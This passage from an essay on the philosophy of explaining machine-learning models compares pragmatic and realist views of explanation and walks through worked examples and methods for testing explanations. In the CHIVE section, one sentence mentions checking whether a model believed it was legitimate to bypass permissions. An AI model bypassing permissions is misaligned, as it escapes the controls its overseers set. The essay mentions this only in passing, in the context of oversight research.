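Yang and colleagues use the regulation of self-driving cars as an example, and a version with invented numbers illustrates both results. Let x be the visibility on the road, from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and let f(x) be the net benefit of allowing the cars to drive. Suppose the explanation is the least-squares line for f, which is flat at 1. One model that fits this explanation has a benefit of 1 at every level of visibility. Another has a benefit of about 2 almost everywhere but −999 in a band of width 0.001 around x = 0.5. Both average 1, so a regulator who cares about the average can ignore the difference, but one who cares about the worst conditions needs to know whether such a band exists and cannot tell from the line.

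The positive result is weaker than it sounds, because a class that contains only constants also meets the conditions, and the least-squares explanation is then the average output. The decision maker doesn't need f because her decision depends on a single number. The result is also fragile. Yang and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small difference between the inputs used for the fit and those that matter for the payoff can remove the whole benefit.

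The negative result depends heavily on the decision maker's ignorance. If the regulator knew that the benefit could not change abruptly between similar levels of visibility, she could rule out the model with the narrow band. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that an explanation is useful in the worst case only if a theory excludes some models in advance. The result also depends on the restriction to linear methods. A cautious regulator would want to know the simple fact that the first model's benefit is never below 0.5, but no linear method can report a model's minimum in general, because the minimum of a mixture of two models need not be the same mixture of their minima. Yang and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem by giving her a recommendation instead of an explanation, but the adviser must then know her payoffs.

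### Whether only the confidence differs

Someone who believes a model has one correct explanation might say that the engineer and the official share it and differ only in how confident they need to be. Both explain the harm by A and B firing together, and the estimate of 1% lies within the range of 0 to 10%. Christiano and colleagues lend this view some support. They think a short proof explains a fact by revealing the structure responsible for it, rather than by ruling out error, and that a heuristic argument could reveal the same structure without the certainty. They also want their estimator to respect proofs, so that whatever supports a guarantee would also support an estimate.

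However, both regulators can be equally certain that the flat line is the least-squares fit. They differ in what they need to know, and this explanation leaves out what the one who worries about the worst conditions needs.

Even for the engineer and the official, the tolerance for error can affect what a short explanation should mention. Suppose that, besides the phrase that sets off both components, there is a second fact about the model. Half of all inputs are in English, and A fires only on those, on 20% of them. B fires on 10% of inputs whether they are in English or not. The phrase is an English one. The two facts have these effects, separately and together:

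| What the explanation mentions | Estimate, presuming independence otherwise | Range that one can prove |
|---|---|---|
| only how often A and B fire | 1% | 0 to 10% |
| also the phrase | 2.7% | 2% to 10% |
| also the role of English | 1% | 0 to 5% |
| also both facts | 2.5% | 2% to 5% |

Suppose the true rate is 2.5% and the explanation has room for only one of the two facts. The engineer should choose the phrase, which brings her estimate close to the true rate, because the role of English would leave her estimate at 1%. The official should choose the role of English, which lowers the upper limit to 5% and lets him approve the model. The phrase would leave that limit at 10%. Their best short explanations state different facts, even though both are true and neither person has made a mistake.

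Someone who believes that a model has one correct explanation can ask for an explanation that includes both facts. That is a good answer for a model this small, because the last row serves both users, who differ only in what they infer from it. But an explanation of a network with billions of parameters has to leave some facts out. A user who presumes that the omissions roughly cancel can drop many small effects that a user who must assume the worst has to bound.

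## Whether an explanation is objectively correct once the question is fixed

The engineer and the official would each include a different true fact in a short explanation of the same model. This raises a doubt about premise 3, because if the purpose of an explanation determines what it mentions, a bank might be able to justify any explanation it likes by choosing a convenient purpose. Philosophers of science debated the same danger in the 1980s, after Bas van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980) proposed that what counts as an explanation depends on what the questioner wants to know.

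### The tower and its shadow

Van Fraassen introduced his proposal with a story. A visitor is having tea on the terrace of a French country house when the shadow of a tower moves towards him, and he complains, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" His host, the Chevalier, takes this as a question and answers it. He had the tower built in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. In his account, the height of the tower, together with the course of the sun and the laws of trigonometry, explains the length of the shadow.

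But that night a housemaid tells the visitor that the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In her account, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

*The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) relates the length l of a tower's shadow to the tower's height h and the sun's angle α by the equation l = h/tan α. Anyone who knows α can deduce l from h or h from l. An older theory treated an explanation as a deduction from scientific laws, so it could not accept one of these deductions and reject the other. Van Fraassen answered that the context determines which one explains, and that a change of context can reverse the direction of explanation.

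In the story, the visitor's interest determines whether he should be given a physical cause or a motive. But it has no bearing on whether the Chevalier made the vow, and if he did not, the maid's explanation is wrong. A realist can add that the cause still came before its effect, because the Chevalier wished for a long shadow before the tower was built.

Van Fraassen's theory describes a why-question by three things:

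- **The topic** is the statement that the questioner wants explained, such as "Adam ate the apple."
- **The contrast class** is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. Why Adam ate the apple and not a pear is one question, and why he ate it instead of refusing it is another.
- **The relevance relation** determines what kind of reason counts. "Why does the blood circulate?" can ask for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or for a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

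Anyone who answers "P, in contrast to the alternatives, because A" claims that P is true, the alternatives are false, A is true, and A is relevant in the way the question requires.

The disputes over Shapley values fit this scheme. The loan applicant's main problem changed from debt to missed payments when the contrast changed from average applicants to accepted ones. Interventional and observational Shapley values differ in the relevance relation. Räz (2024) warns in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that a contrast can also exclude the question that matters. If the bank tells an applicant which similar applications it would have accepted, the bank takes the model for granted, but she may want to know why it used this model rather than one that would have accepted her.

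Making a question precise does not always settle which answer is best. Van Fraassen would judge an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. He had no formula for combining these criteria and doubted that one would be worth having. In one of his examples, a university admitted women at a lower rate than men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. The overall rates differed because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. "Janet applied in history" therefore explains her rejection better than "Janet is a woman", which adds nothing once we know the department.

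The same reasoning favours credit history over age as the explanation for an applicant's score. But van Fraassen adds that one answer can displace another only if both answer the same question, and the auditor asked a different one.

### Whether anything can explain anything

In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's formal theory puts no limit on the relevance relation. Given any two true statements A and P, one can define a relation that holds only between A and P. A is then the only possible answer to "Why P?"

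Kitcher and Salmon's example was the death of John F. Kennedy. The topic is that he died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then seems to explain why he died on that day. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that van Fraassen faced a dilemma: either relevance has no limits and almost anything can explain almost anything, or it has limits and theories must have some objective merit besides agreeing with observation, which he denied.

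Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen by pointing to a limit he had already stated: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context determines only which of the factors found in accepted science are relevant to an explanation. Astral influence is not part of any accepted theory, so van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy without judging any answers to it. Lloyd and Anderson credit Alan Richardson with this reply. Cani also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context, and argues that someone can accept van Fraassen's account of explanation and still be a realist about science.

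Lloyd and Anderson accept that the reply makes a good explanation depend on the science of the day. In their example, someone may reject a question about how smoking history explains a case of lung cancer if he has scientific grounds for a theory that makes smoking irrelevant, but not if he got the theory from a tarot reader. A realist will object that smoking mattered before anyone had a theory about it. Lloyd and Anderson answer that scientists can find out what matters only through their best theories.

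Researchers can check some explanations of a machine-learning model against the model itself. Suppose a bank employee tells an applicant that the model refused her because of the position of Mercury. If Mercury's position is not among the inputs and does not affect any of them, it cannot change her score, and anyone with access to the model can check this. The applicant and the auditor still use different relevance relations because their purposes differ, but neither purpose can make Mercury's position a cause of the refusal. Räz similarly distinguishes harmless from radical dependence on context. Context may determine that the question is which similar inputs would have led to a different output, but any adequate answer must then draw on where the model's outputs actually change.

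*The Scientific Image*, the source of the tower story, supports this division of labour. In its chapter *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen calls "explains" "radically context-dependent", but he also holds that caring more about one sort of question is no reason to think a theory that answers it is more likely to be true. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) opposes a stronger thesis, that the truth of a sentence such as "she was refused because of her debts" depends on which factors and contrasts the context selects. Premise 3 doesn't need that thesis, because it requires only that people with different purposes need answers to different questions.

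### The best answer to a chosen set of questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this middle position into a formula. Let C be a network together with the inputs on which someone wants to understand it. A question q about C has a true answer, q(C), which a researcher could in principle obtain by running the network, if necessary with changed activations. An explanation e gives its own answer, S_e(q). The *risk* of the explanation is its average error:

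L_μ(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

Here D measures how far apart two answers are, and μ gives how often each question comes up. D, μ and the set of allowed explanations make up the explanatory task. The best explanation is the allowed one with the lowest risk.

According to the paper, no choice of task is correct independently of the researcher's purpose, but once she has chosen a task, the risk of each explanation depends only on that task and on C. D also provides the single measure of quality that van Fraassen thought hardly worth seeking, although the researcher must choose that measure.

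Researchers make these choices whenever they use a standard test, often without stating them. When they measure a probe's accuracy, the questions are about the labels of ordinary inputs, the allowed explanations are linear probes, and the error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Interchange intervention accuracy, which Méloux and colleagues used to test explanations of their XOR networks, equals 1 − L_μ(e) when the questions are about activation swaps and every swap counts equally.

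When several explanations tie, as {A} and {B} did in the network with two redundant pathways, the objective answer is the whole set. The paper recommends reporting that set instead of one member chosen arbitrarily.

A weaker form of Kitcher and Salmon's objection also still applies, because the task can be chosen freely. Suppose a lender's model relies heavily on applicants' postcodes, but the lender allows only two explanations, "income" and "debt". Whichever has the lower risk will objectively be the best allowed explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* grants that its framework does not prevent this. It asks researchers to report the task and the *residual risk*, which is the risk of the best allowed explanation. In this case the residual risk would be high, which would reveal that the lender had allowed only poor explanations.

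An explanation can have a low residual risk and still be misleading. If the lender asks only about applicants from one district, the postcode never varies, and an explanation that leaves it out may be perfectly accurate. So a lender can make some misleading explanations accurate by restricting the questions, though only for the questions that remain. It can also make almost any explanation come out best by restricting the alternatives it is compared with. Critics therefore have to examine the choice of task as well as the score.

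### Two straight lines for one curve

A very small model shows when different purposes call for different explanations. The model takes a number x and returns x². Two users want to know what it does, and both will accept only a straight line as an explanation. One has inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other between 1 and 2. Each wants the line with the lowest average squared error on her own inputs.

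The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. For inputs between 0 and 1, the averages of x, x² and x³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The covariance is 1/4 − (1/2)(1/3) = 1/12, and the variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the average point (1/2, 1/3), which makes it x − 1/6. The same calculation for inputs between 1 and 2 gives 3x − 13/6.

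| Explanation | Average squared error, inputs from 0 to 1 | Average squared error, inputs from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 1.339 |
| 3x − 13/6 | 1.339 | 0.0056 |
| 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| x² | 0 | 0 |

If the users ask how much the output rises when x rises by 1, one line gives 1 and the other gives 3. Each line is right for its own user, but for the other user it has 241 times the error of that user's own line. As premise 4 claims, no ranking of lines by accuracy holds for both users. The line 2x − 2/3 is the best fit for the whole range from 0 to 2, but for each user it has 16 times the error of that user's own line.

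The best line also depends on how error is measured. If the user with inputs between 0 and 1 cares about the largest gap between her line and the model, she should choose x − 1/8, which differs from the model by at most 1/8. The least-squares line differs by 1/6 at both ends.

The last row of the table does not fit premise 4. If the users allow curves, both should choose x², which has no error on any input and so ranks first under every choice of inputs and every sensible measure of error. Different purposes require different explanations only if no allowed explanation is exact on all the questions the users ask between them. This can happen even when each user has an exact explanation. If the model returned 0 up to x = 1 and x − 1 after that, each user would have a line with no error, but no single line would be exact for both.

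In the earlier cases too, the conflict came from a limit on the form or length of the explanation. The applicant and the auditor needed different attributions for the model f(x) = x1, but both could have used the statement that the score equals x1 and that x1 has a correlation of 0.8 with youth. The engineer and the official could share an explanation that mentioned both the phrase and the role of English.

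Premise 4 therefore depends on premise 1. Premise 4 fails if an explanation can be simple enough to understand and still give exact answers to every question anyone wants to ask. If a network has no such explanation, users with different questions may have to accept different errors, and the best explanation for one user may not be the best for another. The argument supports its conclusion only for networks without such an explanation.

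### When the inputs change

Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju proved a general version of this in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). They showed that eight popular explanation methods all fit a simple model to the complicated one in some neighbourhood of an input. LIME, for instance, fits a small linear model to the outputs for similar inputs. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. They also proved that no method can be best in every neighbourhood, because an explanation that fits well in one will fit badly in another unless one of the simple models fits well everywhere. They recommended choosing a method that recovers the complicated model exactly whenever it is one of the simple models. However, a method restricted to straight lines cannot recover the model x² exactly.

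Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a small change in the inputs can expose an explanation's errors. Suppose an explanation's average loss is within ε of the true model's on the usual inputs, but at least δ higher than the true model's in some region A. If inputs from A replace a share λ of the usual inputs, the explanation's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least λδ − ε.

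In the curve example, the effect can be large. Suppose 99.9% of inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the rest between 1 and 2. The line x − 1/6 then has an average squared error of about 0.007, so ε is 0.007, and δ is 1.339. If a tenth of the inputs is replaced with inputs between 1 and 2, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.1 × 1.339 − 0.007, or about 0.127, which is 18 times the original error.

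Li's theorem compares an explanation with the true relationships in the data rather than with the model, and he calls the explanation faithful if it reflects those relationships. The theorem still applies to x² because one can treat the model's outputs as the truth that the line should match. In the paper's opening example, which is also about the data, Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula, trained five kinds of model on them, and computed SHAP values for each model. For two of the five, the SHAP values reversed the order of the two least important features, which is another case of the Rashomon effect.

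The title also overstates what the theorem proves. The theorem assumes that the explanation is wrong in some region. Li supports this assumption with the general principle that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. The XOR networks are a counterexample. The explanation "at least one input is 1, and not both" is much simpler than a network with six hidden neurons, and it gives the right output for all four inputs.

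Li proposes combining a set of explanations with similar fidelity into one. The two users' lines have the same fidelity over the whole range from 0 to 2, where each has an average error of 0.672. Averaging them gives the line 2x − 7/6, which lowers the error to 0.339. But on each user's own inputs, this combined line has 61 times the error of her own line. Combining explanations can therefore improve the fit for the population while worsening it for everyone who already had a suitable explanation.

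### Whether networks contain their own explanations

A realist may object to starting with a search for approximations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. A network that handles new inputs well has learned regularities in its training data. These regularities leave structure inside the network, which, on their account, makes a shorter description possible. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure the *ur-explanation*, and they consider an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

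This standard is stricter than predicting outputs because the explanation's intermediate results must also closely match the network's activations at each layer for the inputs under study. A formula for XOR would pass a test of outputs alone, but it would fail this one if the network reached its answers by other steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they consider necessary for the project to succeed. It holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. In the example, this would mean that a human can use x², or something very close to it, as an explanation. If the conjecture is right, many conflicts between users would disappear, since the same accurate account would answer all their questions. If networks also contain many small irregular effects, as the attempts to prove guarantees suggest, there may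 be an ur-explanation that nobody can use.

The claim that there is only one ur-explanation needs a separate argument. A footnote refers to one, but the reference appears as "??" in the published text. The definition of faithfulness also requires choosing inputs, a measure of how close a match is, and a translation between the explanation's steps and the activations. Sutter and colleagues showed that much can depend on the translation.

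Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what she wants to do, and they consider it infeasible for one general method to find explanations that are optimal for all purposes. Their realism concerns what explanations aim at, so it is compatible with premise 3, which concerns the assumptions people may make when they cannot fully reproduce that target.

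Causal abstraction lets realists state their claim more exactly. A network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching results. Once we fix which internal states of the network correspond to which variables in the algorithm, whether it does so is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But a network can implement more than one algorithm. For example, a network that computes a + b and then adds c implements both "add a and b, then add c" and the shorter "add all three numbers", which leaves out the intermediate sum.

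These algorithms do not conflict, and a realist can rank the longer one higher because it contains the shorter one. The placements that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR networks are harder to rank because they locate the same step in different neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that causal abstraction defines when a network implements an algorithm, but not when a limited set of interventions is enough to show that it is the only one that fits. By the paper's standard, realists can keep their view but should show that the evidence leaves only one candidate.

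### Whether the weights are the one true explanation

The simplest realist answer is that every network has one complete explanation, consisting of all its weights and the operations that use them. This explanation determines how the network responds to any input or intervention, so its risk is zero for every question about those responses.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested something similar for science in 1981. As Lloyd and Anderson describe it, Railton's *ideal explanatory text* is a complete and rigorous account of why something happened. An ordinary explanation conveys part of this text, and it is better the more it lets people answer questions about the text's contents. Salmon hoped that the ideal text would supply the objectivity he found lacking in van Fraassen's theory. Lloyd and Anderson replied that the ideal text makes no difference to how scientists explain things, because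 they cannot read it and have to rely on current theories.

This reply is much weaker when the subject is a neural network, because developers can read every weight and repeat any run exactly. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that developers still do not understand the system. They compare the situation to that of a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and can measure and move each atom at will.

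Räz denies that such a complete account is an explanation, because an explanation must rest on facts and people must be able to grasp it. A model's parameters, its training data and the whole history that led to an output meet only the first requirement. To make the account graspable, someone has to omit facts or average over them, and usually distort some. Erasmus and colleagues, who set no limit on complexity, would disagree, but this is partly a dispute about the word "explanation". If the weights count as an explanation, then there is a privileged one, but it doesn't help a clinician who wants to know why a patient's score is 0.9.

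The weights also omit information that some explanations need. They do not contain the distribution of inputs, so an auditor cannot learn from them alone how young applicants fare compared with older ones. They do not show why training produced these weights and not others. Räz classifies explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. Under this classification, using the training procedure to explain the model's behaviour is a different type of explanation from using the trained model to explain a single output.

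The weights can be used to check any shorter explanation of how the network computes. They are enough to establish that x − 1/6 has an average squared error of 0.0056 between 0 and 1, but not whether anyone should care about that interval. A realist could try to use Railton's idea to rank short explanations by how much information they give about the complete text. According to Lloyd and Anderson, however, Railton admitted that he had no satisfactory account of this kind of information. Even with such an account, it is hard to see why either of the two lines should give more information about x² than the other.

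### Approximations that people can use

Pluralists and pragmatists start from the fact that people need an explanation shorter than the model's full set of weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws its pluralism from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Potochnik argued that scientists look for causal patterns and that a single phenomenon belongs to many of them. Scientists idealise to bring out one pattern, meaning they knowingly misdescribe things that matter little to it. Which pattern explains the phenomenon depends on what the researchers are trying to understand.

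Andrés Páez applied a pragmatic view to machine learning in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Philosophers usually require an explanation to be true, and he argued that explanations of many machine-learning models cannot meet this condition. He proposed that researchers instead aim to help people understand a model. A simpler model that approximates the original can do this, and he argued that researchers should choose the approximation to suit its users and their purposes.

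Potochnik's view applies well to the curve x², and realists need not object to it. The average slope of x² is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 3 between x = 1 and x = 2. Both slopes are facts about the same function, and a pluralist denies only that one is the real explanation and the other a substitute.

Páez may concede more than he has to. "The model is x − 1/6" is false, but it can be replaced with a true statement that is no harder to use: "Between 0 and 1, x − 1/6 is the straight line with the lowest average squared error." A user whose inputs lie between 1 and 2 can also see from the longer statement that the line is not meant for her. An approximation becomes a false explanation when someone leaves out the task for which it is the best approximation. Räz asks people at least to label idealisations as such, and he observes that later work often drops the labels.

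People who can choose the model have another option. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose proposal Räz discusses, rejects approximate explanations and recommends models simple enough to understand directly, such as short lists of rules. Räz objects that such a model may predict less well and so be less true to the world, but he cites evidence that simple models can perform about as well as complicated ones on tabular data, which lenders typically use. Where a simple model does perform about as well, a lender could publish it, and an applicant and an auditor could each work out what they need from the same rules, though the auditor would also need data on the applicants.

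## Criteria for judging explanations without assuming a unique one

A lender that keeps a complicated model has to explain it by approximation, and someone must decide which approximations are good enough. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked the explanations in a recent project. Respondents could choose several answers. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, thirteen had relied on sanity checks, twelve had used quantitative metrics, and four had run user studies. Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

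The most common of these checks tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a model diagnoses pneumonia partly from a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful explanation would mention the stamp, and an expert may well reject it. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, although 26 had found explanations moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people sometimes like explanations they misunderstand.

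Practitioners will find little help in the research literature. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. The authors claimed to evaluate faithfulness in 56% of the papers, but only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The language model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of the 25 they checked.

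Testers rarely have a known correct explanation to compare with, and if several explanations can be correct, comparing with only one would not be enough. Researchers have proposed criteria that do not require a known correct explanation.

### Success at the intended job

The simplest criterion is whether an explanation helps its user do something. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safe development of advanced AI, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are stand-ins that researchers can test today. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only if these fail.

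This criterion can rule out an explanation that is accurate by its own standard. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. These two properties correspond roughly to Shapley's axioms of efficiency and additivity, and SHAP has both. The result covers common tasks such as finding spurious features or telling people how to change a decision.

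For example, a hypothetical lender's approval score depends only on an applicant's savings x, and applicants are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 2. Under model f, the score is x. Under model g, it is x up to 1 and 3 − x above 1. Both models have an average score of 1, and both give 1.5 to an applicant whose savings are 1.5. Since savings is the only feature, its SHAP value under either model is her score minus the average, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. But saving more would raise her score under f and lower it under g, and she cannot tell from the attribution which model the lender uses. Running the model once more with savings of 1.6 would distinguish them, because f returns 1.6 and g returns 1.4. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that, once the task is concretely defined, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

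We can apply this criterion only if we can name the task in advance. A reader commenting on the post by Nanda and colleagues objects that this is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world. A correct explanation fails the criterion if nobody can use it yet.

Researchers also have to show that the stand-in resembles the real task. Joshi and colleagues reply to Nanda and colleagues that success on a stand-in supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out rival explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real task. Suppose a probe flags every harmful request in a test set. It may detect harmfulness, or it may detect violent vocabulary, which every harmful request in the set happens to contain. Both explanations predict a perfect score, but they make different predictions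 about a polite request for help with a fraud. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoders fail when the inputs change, which they see as a failure of identification because the training data did not determine which features would carry over to new inputs.

The reply is convincing, but it does not require a unique explanation. A company needs to rule out explanations that would fail on its real task, but it can ignore differences among those that would succeed, as it can with steering vectors that work equally well.

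### Predicting what happens after a change

A more general test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that applies this test to language models. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the model under study 30 times on each of many prompts.
2. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
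3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment it edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the language model Gemma made a coding error, and the agent attributed it to misleading names for the function's parameters. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which anyone can test. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They do not treat the agent's explanations as correct, since a language model wrote them and many probably leave out important details.

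They used these effects to test three tools that read a model's activations. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third is a sparse autoencoder. A predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, saw a transcript, a behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult one of the tools up to five times, but none of these did better than a predictor that had only the transcript. The result held for two models under study, for predictors from three model families, and after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

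The tools sometimes helped. In the Gemma case, one tool's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading parameter names. But in other cases the output misled the predictor or missed what mattered. It usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never whether one caused the other.

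So an explanation can be true and still fail this test because it adds nothing to what its reader already knows. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that most of the behaviours were simple, and that researchers often use such tools to find out what a model believed, such as whether it thought it was legitimate to bypass permissions. But they argue that a claim that the model thought so is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed them if it had thought otherwise, which is again a prediction about a changed case. They therefore want causal claims based on these tools to count only as suggestive evidence.

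The measured effects are estimates. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the CHIVE pipeline with 10 responses per prompt instead of 30. If a behaviour's true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points with 10 responses and about 13 with 30.

Applying the criterion also requires choosing which edits to test. An explanation that predicts the effect of renaming parameters may be useless for predicting the effect of a user writing in another language. Even perfect predictions for every possible input would be compatible with several explanations of what happens inside the model. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for one XOR network, all of which predict the same outputs. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an explanation as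 a claim about behaviour that such experiments can test.

### Simplicity and other virtues

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. *Evaluating Explanations* treats simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, which are reasons for choosing one valid explanation over another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can therefore accept the complete trace of a computation as a valid explanation but still reject it as a bad one.

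There are two different reasons to prefer a simple explanation. The first is that readers can follow it more easily. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, empirical studies suggest that people can mentally simulate a model only if it has a handful of interacting parts. The second is a belief that the network itself works in a simple way, which may be false. For example, in the network whose output is 1 if either A or B is 1, each of the two smallest circuits leaves out half of the mechanism.

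*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity as a way to restrict which explanations are allowed, or to give some more weight before looking at the evidence. It recommends this mainly when the allowed explanations are so flexible that too many fit. If the network has redundant pathways, the better remedy is to ask more questions about it, usually with more targeted interventions.

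Even then, simplicity may not select a single explanation, as the tie between {A} and {B} shows. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. Someone who has the concept "differ" can describe XOR in one step, "the inputs differ", while someone who builds the description from "or", "and" and "not both" needs three. Two readers who count steps can therefore rank the same two explanations differently.

Simplicity also competes with accuracy. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite a proposal by Anders Søgaard to minimise a weighted sum of an explanation's error and its size. Suppose one explanation has an error of 0.10 and two parts, and another has an error of 0.02 and six parts. They tie if each part adds a penalty of 0.02 to the error. The longer explanation is better if the penalty is lower, and the shorter one is better if it is higher. The model doesn't determine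 this penalty. A developer who is debugging the model may set it low, while a user who has a minute to decide whether to trust one prediction may set it high.

### Beating a randomised network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional situation shown. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

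*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this case and proposes a similar control for neural networks. A researcher applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights, which cannot contain anything learned in training. Let T_obs be the explanation's score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let T_1 to T_B be the scores that the method achieves on B randomised networks. The p-value is

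p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 7 out of 100 randomised networks match the score, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so at least 20 are needed to get below the usual limit of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to BERT, a language model from Google. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They did the same for 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so it may have learned something about sentiment that the test was not sensitive enough to confirm.

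A random network can do well because it still produces different activations for different words. In a second experiment, the probes had to identify parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks. The paper explains that much of this information is already in the representations of individual words and remains after random layers process them. The other layers may therefore contain the information even though training them may not have put it there.

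Researchers must also choose what to randomise. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The researchers kept the trained representations of words and randomised only the layers that process them. Probes on the word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location (measured by R²). Passing the representations through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and probes on the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than that. This comparison tested whether the later layers add to what the word representations already provide, whereas randomising everything would have tested whether the model had learned anything about location.

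The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to use a probe to sort reviews can compare its performance with guessing, and doesn't need to know whether a random network would work equally well. Someone who claims that BERT has learned to represent sentiment needs a comparison with randomised networks, which shows how high the score could be if the claim were false.

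Several incompatible explanations can pass the test, because it shows only that a score is too high to come from an untrained network. For example, the circuits {A} and {B} have the same score on the trained network, so they get the same p-value.

### Agreement between methods

The biologist Richard Levins wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If several imperfect methods, each prone to different errors, give the same result, the result is unlikely to be due to any one method's errors. Schuster and Boge apply this idea to explanations, with two requirements:

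- **Explanatory robustness.** Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same model or prediction, and different explanations for clearly different ones.
- **Explanation method robustness.** A single method should give similar explanations for similar models or predictions, and different explanations for clearly different ones.

For a prediction z, the first requirement includes the condition d(X(z), φ(X′(z))) < ε. Here X(z) and X′(z) are the two methods' explanations, φ translates the second into the form of the first, d measures how far apart they are, and ε is the difference the user will tolerate. Each method must meet the second requirement before anyone compares it with others.

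This order matters because methods can agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Schuster and Boge cite a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. Many of the maps looked strikingly similar whether the network was trained or still had its random initial weights. If two such methods do little more than trace the outlines of objects, they will agree on every image and every network, but their agreement will reflect only a shared bias. Checking each method on clearly different models exposes this problem.

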